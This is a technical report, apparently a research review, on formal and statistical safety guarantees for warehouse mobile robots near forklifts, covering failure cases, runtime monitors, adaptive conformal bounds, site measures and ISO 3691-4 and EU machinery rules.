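### Racks, pallets and changed layouts

Racks and tall loads hide forklifts from robots and robots from drivers. The formula assumes the robot knows about every obstacle nearby, which is false at a blind corner.

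Moldovan and colleagues calculate that a forklift may go no faster than 6.6 km/h if its driver can see only 2 m ahead. They assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 10 m/s², which is slightly more than the acceleration of a falling object. With the 2 m/s² assumed for the driver in the aisle, the limit is 5.3 km/h. If the robot can also see only 2 m ahead, the passive safety formula limits it to 0.63 m/s, or to 0.32 m/s if forklifts may approach at 4.0 m/s.

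Moving a few pallets can invalidate a guarantee. The robot at the crossing needs 1.5 m to stop, and it can stop in time because the forklift comes into view when the robot is still 2 m from the forklift's strip. If pallets stacked beside the corner hide the forklift until the robot is 1 m away, the robot will stop half a metre inside the strip.

Such changes are routine. According to MHW Magazine's *BlueBotics brings forklifts and warehouse robots under one control system*, human drivers can leave loads in different places, whereas robots generally use designated drop-off points. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) points out that if each vehicle carried its own safety controller for restricted zones, a site would have to update every controller after each layout change.

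The passive safety rule needs no map, so it works for a pallet in a new place as long as the robot detects it in time. Methods that rely on maps or recordings are more fragile. MiR tells customers not to rely on forbidden zones drawn on the robot's map, because an error in the robot's estimated position can lead the robot into one. A world model trained when drivers slowed down at a narrow corner may keep predicting slow forklifts there even if the corner was later widened.

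### Wet floors and worn brakes

The proof also assumes a minimum braking rate. Suppose oil on the floor halves the robot's braking rate to 0.5 m/s² while the filter still calculates with 1 m/s². A forklift that keeps to 2.2 m/s can then reach the robot after 1.45 seconds, while the robot is still moving at almost 0.9 m/s. The robot is then moving faster than in the collision with the speeding forklift, although nobody has broken a traffic rule. At the crossing, the halved braking rate would let the robot enter the forklift's strip at 1 m/s.

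Forkliftaction's *Goldilocks and forklift speed* says that slick conditions also make a forklift's stopping distance much greater, but gives no figures. The *Multispectral* dataset's documentation notes that a heavy load can change braking distance substantially too. If the forklift brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the distance its driver needs to stop from 2.2 m/s grows from 3.41 to 4.62 m, so the passive friendly safety guarantee fails too.

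Manufacturers often state performance for good conditions. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Specifications* (2023) gives positioning accuracy for an unloaded robot on a flat, clean surface with few or no moving obstacles. The company's *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) includes a brake test among the steps for putting the robot into service, but a robot that passes may still have weaker brakes a year later. *Low-Power Impact Detection and Localization on Forklifts Using Wireless IMU Sensors* (Ramaut, Buyle and colleagues, 2025) describes wear, rough terrain and deliberate misuse as part of a forklift's working life. This makes weak brakes plausible, but it does not show how common they are.

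### Falling goods

In the proofs, racks never move and every other obstacle moves along the floor. Both assumptions failed in a case described in Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases* (OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator). In December 2020, a truck in a cold-storage warehouse struck one upright of a rack. The 231-foot (70 m) racking system collapsed, and much of its 1.5 million pounds of stock fell. A worker 200 feet (61 m) from the impact died.

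The truck was moving at 5 mph, almost exactly the 2.2 m/s that the robot in the aisle assumes as a safe upper limit. No rule about the distance between robot and forklift could have prevented this death. The driver was switching the truck from manual to automated operation, so it can be unclear at the moment of an accident whether a vehicle is human-driven or a robot.

A single falling carton can also cause a collision. It takes about one second to fall from a shelf 5 m up, while the robot needs 1.6 seconds to react and stop. If the carton lands less than 1.35 m in front of the robot, the robot may hit it while still moving.

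### Machines from other makers

Robots from one maker can follow a common traffic rule, such as reserving a stretch of floor before entering it, but forklift drivers don't make reservations, and robots from another maker may use a different system.

Robots don't need a shared system for passive safety, provided each stays below the top speed that the others assume. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle will both stop before they touch. But if neither can reverse, they may stand there until someone moves them. BlueBotics, which makes navigation and fleet software, says its new system tracks both robots and forklifts, which reduces such deadlocks and also near misses between the two kinds of vehicle. MHW Magazine reports this claim without figures.

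In Safety News Alert, an inspector describes a fatal accident that shows what can happen when human-operated vehicles in the same aisle work under different rules. Two order-picking trucks followed wires, while a third truck, restocking the racks, could enter any aisle freely. Its operator said he had to tell the pickers not to drive up to him. He accidentally lifted one of their trucks from behind, and in the confusion that followed, a worker was crushed between the two picking trucks. The inspector also blamed a lack of training and experience.

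### When stopping causes the accident

A robot can satisfy passive safety and still cause a collision by stopping. Its scanner may report an obstacle that isn't there, which MiR says can happen in strong direct light. Suppose a robot and a forklift behind it are both moving at 1.5 m/s when sunlight through a loading door makes the robot brake. The robot stops within 1.125 m. The forklift driver takes one second to react, then brakes at 2 m/s², so the forklift needs 2.06 m to stop. If it was less than 0.94 m behind, it hits the robot.

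Stronger brakes on the robot make this worse. Doubling its braking rate almost halves the passive safety distance, but the forklift then has to stay at least 1.5 m behind. A driver who reacts more slowly also needs more room. Forkliftaction's *Adapting Technology for Improved Forklift Safety* gives 1.5 to 2 seconds as a typical driver's reaction time. With a two-second reaction time and the robot's original brakes, the required gap is 2.44 m.

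According to the same article, a driver at 16.1 km/h may need as much as 9.7 m to stop. This looks too low, since the driver may travel up to 8.9 m of that while reacting, which leaves only 0.8 m for braking. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 5 m. If a robot stops across the aisle 8 m ahead, the driver has to swerve or hit it.

Drivers sometimes swerve to avoid a collision. OSHA's *Employee killed after running into forklift* describes a 1989 case in which a forklift driver who was backing up turned to avoid a running worker, but the worker ran into the side of the truck, fell and died. No robot was involved, and the available reports do not describe a driver who swerved around a robot and struck a rack. But a driver who swerves in a narrow aisle has little room to avoid the racks, and the cold-storage collapse shows how much damage one impact can do.

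A stopped vehicle can still be dangerous. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the death of a 45-year-old worker at a bottled-water plant in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped, as designed, because its sensors detected an obstacle. Investigators believe the obstacle was a strip of torn plastic wrap, and that the worker reached under the raised forks to remove it without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him.

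The passive safety formula contains only the vehicle's driving speed, so it would have remained true while the forks came down. A specification for a vehicle with moving forks must also cover the forks' motion and state when the vehicle may start again.

### Drivers learn from the robots

Robots can also change how people drive. A forklift driver who has met a robot a hundred times and always seen it brake has less reason to slow down for it.

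This undermines guarantees based on recordings. In the earlier conformal prediction example, drivers slowed down at the corner in 18 of 19 recordings, so engineers got an error bound of 44 cm that should hold in 90% of crossings. Suppose these recordings come from the robots' first month. A year later, half the drivers keep going at 3 m/s. The robot still predicts a gap of at least 1.36 m and drives on, but the prediction is badly wrong in half the crossings instead of at most a tenth. The old crossings are not exchangeable with the new ones, so the theorem no longer applies.

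Correcting the bound with new recordings would also change the robot's behaviour. With a bound of 2.1 m, the robot would brake at every crossing, which gives drivers even less reason to slow down. The new recordings would also show only how drivers treat a robot that brakes. If the site later made its robots more assertive, some drivers might become more careful and others might not notice the change until too late. Engineers could not use earlier recordings to estimate how many drivers would respond in each way.

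Drivers' habits are less of a problem for the passive safety proof, which doesn't depend on them as long as drivers obey the speed limit. However, drivers who expect every robot to give way may also be more willing to speed.

The evidence for this kind of adaptation is indirect. In MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist*, Jim Ryan, whose company sells a warning device for blind corners, says some customers report higher productivity because drivers no longer stop repeatedly at junctions that may be clear. If he is right, recordings made before the device was installed would overstate how often drivers stop afterward. Ryan also says people stop paying attention to alarms that go off constantly. At the water plant, torn plastic frequently set off the vehicles' alarms. Workers may have become used to clearing the plastic without using the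 emergency stop, although the investigators did not establish this.

Research on how people react to mobile robots has mostly dealt with people on foot. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) found that, overall, a robot's speed and path affected how safe people felt and how much distance they kept during a simulated loading task more than its shelf height did. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) trained its safety filters on motion-capture recordings of robots and pedestrians. A pedestrian can stop almost at once and step aside, so these data provide little information about a person driving a loaded forklift.

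A before-and-after study would be more informative and could show how drivers change their speed and stopping habits after robots arrive. In *Forklift safety, traffic engineering and intelligent transport systems*, Horberry, Larsson and colleagues (2004) used this design to evaluate safety measures for forklifts and pedestrians at two Australian manufacturing sites, but those measures did not include robots.

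### How thin the record is

Forklift accidents are common. Moldovan and colleagues cite 19,758 accidents with industrial trucks in Germany in 2022, eight of them fatal. The National Safety Council publishes yearly counts of US forklift deaths, though a new classification in 2023 makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. Neither source shows how many of these accidents involved a robot.

Robot accidents are harder to find. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims in the largest state-run workers' compensation system in the US. Of these, only 64 involved mobile robots, and four came from the transport, warehousing and utilities sector. The last figure is not a count of warehouse accidents, because a car maker's or retailer's warehouse may belong to a different sector.

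Suresh and colleagues had to identify the claims by searching for keywords in descriptions of one to three sentences. If a driver swerved around a robot and hit a rack, the description might mention only the forklift. Robot-related claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, but 87% of them involved robots fixed in one place, so we can infer very little about mobile robots from the decline.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them (30%), which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. In Ohio, mobile robots were involved in 6% of the claims. The higher share in the OSHA reports could mean that mobile robots cause more serious injuries, or that they had become more common by then. The two sources cover different periods and different kinds of injury, so comparing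 them can't show which explanation is right.

Neither study reports how many hours the robots worked or how often they met forklifts. Without those figures, 64 claims could mean that mobile robots are very safe or that Ohio had very few of them.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, says that a standard classification of robot-related injuries would help identify cases. Investigators in Washington State still search for them by keyword. In 2012, after an automated vehicle had fatally pinned a worker against a rack, an OSHA spokesman said the agency had "not had this type of event before", according to Material Handling & Logistics' *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012). He found only three earlier citations involving such vehicles. Bostelman (2013), in *AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety*, mentioned published accidents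 in which automated vehicles' sensors had failed to detect nearby workers.

Near misses should be much more frequent than injuries and so would provide more data, but none of these sources counts near misses between robots and forklifts. The technology to record them exists. In *Analysis of the Operation of Industrial Trucks based on Position Data*, Schyga, Rose and colleagues (2021) developed software that calculates a truck's speed from position data, detects harsh braking and maps both. Such a map could show where drivers exceed 2.2 m/s.

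The measurements need careful filtering because small position errors become large speed errors. If two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart are each off by 5 cm in opposite directions, a forklift moving at 2.2 m/s can appear to be moving at 3.2 m/s. Ramaut and colleagues' wireless sensors detect impacts on forklifts instead, so they could reveal unreported collisions but not near misses.

Public recordings of robot traffic are also scarce. Klein and Jeong (2026), in *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, published positions, speeds and job records from nine eight-hour shifts, and kept the delays and blocked routes in the data. But the robots worked in a laboratory that reproduced the supply of parts to a production line. At ten crossings an hour, with a forklift present in 2% of them, even 72 hours of recordings from a real warehouse would contain only about 14 forklift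 encounters, fewer than the 19 that the statistical guarantees require for a 95% bound.

Large warehouse operators probably have far more data than this. Until they publish it, outsiders cannot check how often forklifts exceed the speed that a proof assumes.

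## How can a robot notice that its model no longer holds, and what can it do then?

A robot that can detect when a forklift is breaking the speed limit doesn't need an estimate of how often forklifts do so. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. If an assumption fails, the monitor can hand control to the fallback controller, but this helps only if it detects the failure early enough.

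### From a proof to a check on sensor readings

The monitor has to detect the first departure from the model, while the robot can still stop. Platzer points out in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that monitoring the safety specification itself is too late, because the system is already unsafe when the alarm goes off. For passive safety, the alarm would go off only once the robot had collided with something.

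Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a monitor from the proved model. Their main example is a water tank. A controller reads the water level at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and sets a flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next reading. Once a theorem prover has shown that this tank never overflows, ModelPlex works in four steps:

1. It reverses the question. The safety proof covers every run of the model, but the monitor only asks whether at least one run leads from the previous sensor reading to the current one.
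2. It writes this question as a logical formula, with $x$ for the previous level and $x^+$ for the current one, and tries to prove it for all possible readings.
3. The attempt has to fail, because some pairs of readings don't fit the model. Along the way, the prover removes everything that would be slow to evaluate. For example, it replaces the differential equation with its solution.
4. The conditions that remain unproved are plain arithmetic. Together they form the monitor.

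For the tank, with maximum level $m$, chosen flow $f^+$ and time $t^+$ since the last reading, the result is

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

During operation, the computer only has to insert the numbers. ModelPlex can produce three kinds of monitor in this way:

- A model monitor compares the last two readings and checks whether the model can explain the change.
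- A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors or valves, and replaces it with the fallback if the proved model doesn't allow it.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the system would stay safe until the next reading even if its motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the model monitor, the system is safe at each of those readings. This guarantee does not cover the time between readings or after the latest one. The prediction monitor covers the time until the next reading, but only for deviations up to a known maximum size. No controller can guarantee safety if the deviation has no limit.

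Mitsch and Platzer also simulated the tank, with a reading every two seconds. The controller monitor blocked an unsafe command immediately. An unplanned inflow began at 12 seconds but went undetected until the next reading, at 14 seconds. By then the inflow had raised the level by a tenth of the tank's maximum, and the fallback worked only because the tank still had room.

For a ground robot, the prover took about 23 seconds to derive a controller monitor with 108 arithmetic and logical operators. Mitsch and colleagues print a version for passive safety that contains the passive safety distance and requires the obstacle's measured speed to be at most $V$, so the robot checks the assumption about the driver.

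Monitors derived from exact models raise too many alarms because real clocks drift and real sensors are slightly off. In the 2014 version of *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model before deriving the monitor. If alarms are still frequent, they recommend revising the model.

### A speed check for the forklift

The simplest monitor for the robot in the aisle compares two measured positions of the forklift, $\hat o_t$ and $\hat o_{t+\varepsilon}$, taken $\varepsilon$ seconds apart:

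$$\lVert \hat o_{t+\varepsilon} - \hat o_t \rVert \le V\varepsilon + 2\Delta.$$

$V$ is the assumed top speed, 2.2 m/s, and $\Delta$ is the largest error of a single reading. $\Delta$ counts twice because both readings can be wrong. If $\Delta$ is 5 cm and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the robot raises an alarm only when the forklift appears to move more than 32 cm. A forklift at 4.0 m/s moves 40 cm in that time, but the robot may measure only 30 cm and raise no alarm.

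Comparing readings taken further apart in time makes the check more sensitive but delays the alarm. During the delay, the robot may still be accelerating towards the forklift. The last column of the table shows how far away a forklift approaching at 4.0 m/s must be at the first reading for the robot to stop before contact.

| Time between readings | Permitted displacement | Speeds that always raise an alarm | First reading needed at 4.0 m/s |
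|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.32 m | above 4.2 m/s | alarm not certain |
| 0.2 s | 0.54 m | above 3.2 m/s | 8.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.20 m | above 2.6 m/s | 11.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.30 m | above 2.4 m/s | 15.8 m |

A robot can run all four checks at once, but speeds between 2.2 and 2.6 m/s may still go undetected for more than half a second. Engineers can allow for this by using 2.6 m/s in the passive safety formula, which lengthens the distance from 4.98 to 5.64 m.

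If the robot had first detected the speeding forklift at 4.98 m, the monitor would not have prevented the collision. The safety filter would have braked after 0.1 seconds because the gap had become too short, and the monitor's alarm would have come no earlier. The monitor also cannot help if a driver keeps to the speed limit until the forklift is 5 m away and then accelerates.

A prediction monitor requires little extra room, but its guarantee is limited. If a forklift moves at 4.0 m/s for one 0.1-second cycle, the robot needs another 18 cm, or 5.16 m in total. This is enough only if the driver has slowed back to 2.2 m/s by the time the robot starts to brake. If the driver keeps speeding, the robot still needs the full 7.95 m.

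If the alarm comes in time, the robot can stop and start again under a new assumption. The passive safety proof assumes only that the robot starts at rest, so a stopped robot meets this condition wherever the forklift is. The proof also allows a different top speed for each obstacle, so the robot could assume a top speed of 4.0 m/s or more for this forklift for the rest of the shift. The guarantee would then be valid again, but the robot would have to drive much more slowly near the forklift. The robot would lose the guarantee again if the driver exceeded the new assumed speed.

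### Detectors for unfamiliar situations

ModelPlex requires a model expressed in physical quantities and a proof about that model, so it does not apply directly to a learned world model. Statistical detectors instead test for signs that the current situation differs from the training data.

One way to notice that a model no longer holds is to compare its predictions with what happens. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a trained world model continuously predicts the next several states, and the program raises an alarm if the average prediction error exceeds a threshold. This assumes that the robot's policy is also unreliable wherever the model is wrong, since both learned from the same data.

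At the crossing, this detector would have to raise the alarm within a quarter of a second, because the robot is moving at 2 m/s and has only half a metre to spare when the forklift comes into view. Suppose the model predicts that the driver will slow to 2 m/s, but the forklift keeps going at 3 m/s. The error then grows by 25 cm every quarter of a second. With a threshold of 44 cm, the detector raises the alarm at the second comparison, after half a second, and the robot stops half a metre inside the strip. A threshold of 20 cm would be just low enough to prevent this, but it would also cause more false alarms.

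A robot can compute a novelty score without waiting for an outcome, because the score measures how unusual the current latent state is compared with those in earlier recordings. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures of robot arms from the latent states of a world model, uses several such methods for comparison. One of them, RND, learns what the latent states of successful runs look like. Another, Gauge, sorts runs into successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. For methods that need a threshold, *Foresight* sets it with held-out successful runs. As with UNISafe, the latent filter that treats uncertainty as failure, this limits false alarms but not missed dangers. A forklift moving at 4 m/s may also look ordinary in a single image, so the novelty score could stay low.

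UNISafe measures how much several small networks disagree. A robot can also measure disagreement among several complete world models, called an ensemble. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes strong disagreement as a sign that a model is extrapolating beyond its training data, where a single network tends to be overconfident.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same recordings can share an error, as UNISafe's networks did in the slippery zone. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that long predictions in recurrent world models can drift towards situations that are common in the training data. The models then agree more and more, while their shared prediction moves further from what would really happen. An ensemble also cannot flag something that its inputs don't reveal. If the latent state contains no information about oil on the floor, no model can distinguish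 the oil's effect from random noise.

These detectors can give a robot an extra reason to slow down, but the lack of an alarm is not a good reason to drive closer to a forklift. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes a similar division of roles, in which the world model passes its predictions, its uncertainty and any unconfirmed assumptions to a separate safety filter. The filter then decides, under its own assumptions, whether to accept, modify or reject the robot's planned action. Among other things, the system checks whether the sensor data are recent and whether the fallback is still feasible.

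### Error bounds that follow the traffic

A conformal error bound from the robots' first month may be wrong a year later if drivers have stopped slowing down. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keeps adjusting the bound. It replaces the fixed failure probability $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$, which it updates after each prediction:

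$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A failure lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next bound, and each success narrows it slightly.

Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on $N_T$, the number of failures in the first $T$ predictions. If the working value starts at $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is at most one half, their result for any sequence of data whatsoever is

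$$|N_T - \alpha T| \le 1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}.$$

With the adaptive method, the share of failures approaches $\alpha$ in the long run, even if drivers change their habits or deliberately try to fool the robot. Gibbs and Candès tested the fixed and adaptive methods by predicting how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed method failed badly, while the adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target, measured over windows of 500 trading days.

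The long-run guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the number of failures can differ from the target by up to 181, so the bound could fail in 28% of 1,000 crossings. A robot with ten crossings an hour would have to work for 1,810 hours before the theorem guaranteed a failure rate of at most 11%.

A larger step size shortens this period, but it does not protect the next crossing. In the earlier example with 19 recordings, the 90% bound is 44 cm and the largest error is 2.1 m. The robot relies on the 44 cm bound and drives on, but the forklift keeps its speed and the bound fails. With $\gamma = 0.05$, this failure lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.055, so the bound rises to 2.1 m and the robot brakes at the next crossing. Each success then raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005. After nine successes the bound is back at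 44 cm and the robot drives on again, so the cycle repeats if the next driver also keeps going. The bound then fails in exactly one crossing in ten, as promised, but that is always the crossing where the robot relies on it to drive on.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that enforcing a strict long-run guarantee makes a method's bounds fluctuate even when traffic doesn't change. Over 10,000 crossings, a perfectly calibrated 90% bound fails about 1,000 times, and chance alone typically shifts this number by about 30. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the adaptive method has to stay within 19 of the target, so it must correct for bad luck as if traffic had changed. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid these fluctuations if the permitted deviation in the number of failures grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of predictions. They construct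 such a method, which uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the long-run limit requires it.

Guaranteeing coverage at each moment requires an assumption about the data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives guarantees for shorter periods, but these imply coverage at a particular time only if the probability of failure changes smoothly as the prediction bound widens. If drivers either slow down or keep going, that probability jumps instead. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that reacts faster to changes and has the same long-run guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies adaptive bounds to robots that plan around other moving agents. In a warehouse, such bounds are a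 reasonable way to keep predictions up to date, but they cannot replace keeping enough distance for a driver who doesn't slow down.

### Missed forklifts, false alarms and bad places to stop

None of these monitors reacts to a forklift that the sensors miss. The speed check compares two position readings, so it can't flag a forklift that has none. It also passes if the scanner measures the forklift's body but misses the forks, since the body keeps to the speed limit. An independent source of positions can reveal some of these errors. For example, the robot could raise an alarm if a forklift's radio tag gives a position in the scanner's plain view and the scanner detects nothing there.

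False alarms are a problem because real violations are rare. Suppose 30 robots each make ten crossings an hour, one crossing in a thousand is abnormal, and a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of normal crossings. Staff would see about 15 false alarms an hour and a genuine one roughly every three hours. They would probably soon ignore the alarm or switch the detector off. The forklift speed check should do better because it raises no false alarms as long as the position error stays within its stated limit, so its alarms are worth investigating.

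Stopping can itself cause a collision, so the robot's response should depend on the strength of the evidence. The forklift behind it needs a following distance of 0.94 m if the robot brakes at its full 1 m/s², but only 0.33 m if the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s². Gentle braking would be a sensible response to a high novelty score in an apparently empty aisle. If a forklift is approaching at 4 m/s, the robot should brake fully unless it can reach a gap between the racks.

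The robot also needs a rule for when to start moving again. If it restarts as soon as one pair of readings passes, a measurement near the threshold can make it stop and start repeatedly, and drivers will find it hard to predict. Requiring several seconds without an alarm before it restarts would prevent most of these repeated stops.

### Making the warehouse match the model

Instead of waiting for an assumption to fail, the operator can change the site so that it seldom does.

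| Measure | Assumption it supports | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter on every forklift | no forklift exceeds $V$ | robots keep too short a distance from that truck |
| Barriers between lanes | no forklift enters the robots' lane | a driver who gets in meets robots that expect only stationary obstacles |
| Position tags | robots know where every forklift is, even behind racks | a truck with a dead or missing tag looks like an empty aisle |
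| Fixed cameras at aisle ends | robots get early warning of a forklift near the corner | the corner becomes blind again |
| Mirrors at aisle ends | drivers can see a robot in time to brake | a driver who doesn't look brakes too late |
| One traffic system for all vehicles | a robot and a forklift never use the same stretch of aisle at once | a driver who ignores an instruction enters an aisle reserved for a robot |

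A speed limiter fits the passive safety proof best, because the top speed is the only fact about the driver that the proof uses. If a limiter lets a truck go 10% too fast, the robot needs only another 0.36 m. A hired truck without a limiter is more dangerous. With limiters installed, an alarm from the robots' speed check also identifies a particular truck that needs repair.

Barriers save the most space. In a lane without forklifts, robots need a static safety distance of 1.35 m instead of 4.98 m. But a driver may enter the lane to fetch a fallen carton, so the robots should return to the longer distance as soon as they detect anything moving that isn't a robot. Drivers can cross a painted line, so a proof should not treat it as a barrier. The lanes will usually have to cross somewhere, and the original problem remains at the crossing.

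Position tags and cameras give the robot more time. At the crossing, a camera that detects the forklift 12 m from the robot's path, instead of 6 m, increases the time the robot has before it must react from 0.25 to 2.25 seconds, which is enough for some of the slower detectors. However, the robot must not take a missing signal to mean that the aisle is empty. If the camera fails, the robot should assume that a forklift may be coming. If a tag stops reporting, the robot can assume that the truck may be anywhere it could have reached since its last message. At 2.2 m/s, that is a circle with a radius of 4.4 m after two seconds. The robot can't make this estimate for a visiting truck that never had a tag.

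Mirrors are cheap and need no network. They don't guarantee that a driver will react within the one second that passive friendly safety assumes, but they make it more plausible.

According to MHW Magazine, the BlueBotics system that tracks robots and forklifts also assigns jobs to both, and drivers accept theirs on a screen in the cab. This could keep robots and forklifts out of the same aisle most of the time. The system also records where forklifts set down pallets, which might help a site find corners that have become blind. But unless the system can also control the forklifts' brakes, only the robots are certain to follow its instructions, so they still need the passive safety distance in case a driver doesn't.

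A site that can afford only one of these measures should probably start with speed limiters. They work without a network or any change to the robots, and a broken limiter affects one truck, whereas a failure of the traffic system could affect the whole building.

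## What do safety standards and the law accept as evidence today?

Even with a proof or a statistical bound, a manufacturer has to meet safety standards and, in Europe, the law on machinery before putting a mobile robot on the market. These rules deal mostly with the equipment that detects a person and applies the brakes, and much less with how the robot plans.

### Stopping for people

The main international standard for mobile robots is ISO 3691-4, which calls them driverless industrial trucks. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) summarizes its first edition. The standard lists 27 safety functions and sets a minimum reliability for each except steering. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, show that the safety functions are reliable enough, test the robot and document the results.

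The requirements also depend on the zone. If there is more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, a robot with active person detection may drive at its full rated speed. If it mutes the detection, it may go no faster than 0.3 m/s, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings.

The current standard requires the robot to stop before it or its load touches a stationary person. The older European standard, EN 1525, required only a signal that would enable the brakes to stop the robot, so manufacturers now have to assess the sensors and brakes together. However, TÜV Rheinland notes that the current standard does not cover people who approach the robot or step into its path from the side.

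This requirement amounts to static safety for people. The robot in the aisle needs 1.35 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. If its scanner triggers the brakes at exactly that distance from a forklift approaching at 2.2 m/s, the two collide about 0.4 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 1.2 m/s. Passive safety would have required a distance of 4.98 m.

The standard's wording on detection also covers only people. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current edition, defines the detection system as one that detects "persons in the path of a truck", and the headings of the matching requirements and tests also refer to persons. A certified robot will often stop for a forklift anyway, because a laser scanner responds to any solid object in its plane. But passing a test with a person does not show that the robot can detect a pair of low forks. The next edition would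 be a good place to add a test with forks, and DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) gives 9 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on a draft of that edition.

European law is broader. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed, protected zone or to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle in its vicinity" that could create a danger. Manufacturers may have to do both. A forklift counts as such an obstacle, so a manufacturer may need evidence about forklifts that the standard's person tests do not provide.

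In North America, the standards B56.5 and R15.08 have a similar scope, according to the software company Fabrico. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a contributed article in EHS Today, explains that Part 2 of R15.08 requires companies that use mobile robots to assess the risks of each site before installation. It mentions floor conditions, overhead obstructions and tight passages. At a site with forklifts, the assessment should also cover forklift speeds and any blind corners, because the passive safety proof depends on both.

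### Performance levels

The reliability requirements in ISO 3691-4 use performance levels, a scale from ISO 13849-1. Each level covers a range of rates at which a safety function fails dangerously, meaning it would no longer protect someone who needed it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
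| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Person detection and brake control have to reach level d, while parking brake control needs only level b. At the highest failure rate level d allows, a fleet of 30 robots that each work 6,000 hours a year would have one dangerous failure of a given function about every five and a half years. The failure would injure someone only if they were in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

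Engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the components, the use of duplicate circuits and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They must also follow rules for avoiding design errors, but the rate does not measure whether the design suits the site. For example, if a working scanner sweeps above a low fork and misses it, the miss does not count as a failure.

### A scanner that overrides the planner

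On most mobile robots, a certified scanner and brake circuit can stop the robot whatever its planner proposes:

1. A laser scanner monitors a protective field, an area of floor in front of the robot.
2. A safety controller lengthens the field as the robot speeds up, so that the field always covers the stopping distance.
3. If anything enters the field, the scanner switches off a signal. A cut cable has the same effect.
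4. Without the signal, the safety controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes.
5. The robot can restart only once the field is clear.

This arrangement is a simple safety filter with the brakes as its fallback controller, but it doesn't calculate where a forklift could go.

This is a serious weakness at the crossing. Suppose the protective field extends 1.5 m straight ahead, which is the robot's stopping distance at 2 m/s. The forklift reaches the robot's path after 2.0 seconds. By then the robot's front is 0.8 m past the forklift's strip, but its last 20 cm are still inside. The forklift hits the robot's side without entering the field. If the field also extended half a metre to each side, the scanner would detect the forklift 0.17 seconds before contact, which is far too late.

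### Should a learned component be part of the safety function?

EHS Today's article argues that AI should never be responsible for stopping the robot. AI can choose routes and learn from repeated trips, but its behaviour in unusual situations is unpredictable. The article compares this with a chatbot inventing an answer, except that the error affects a 3,000-pound (1.4-tonne) vehicle moving near workers. The stopping system should therefore follow defined, verifiable rules and keep working when the navigation system misreads its surroundings or fails.

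Engineers calculate performance levels using component failure rates and redundancy, which is another reason to keep learned components out. A manufacturer can measure how often a relay fails, and a second relay can take over when it does. A neural network can misread an image without any component failing, and a second copy would make the same mistake. Engineers would have to know how often such images occur at the site, which may change with the traffic.

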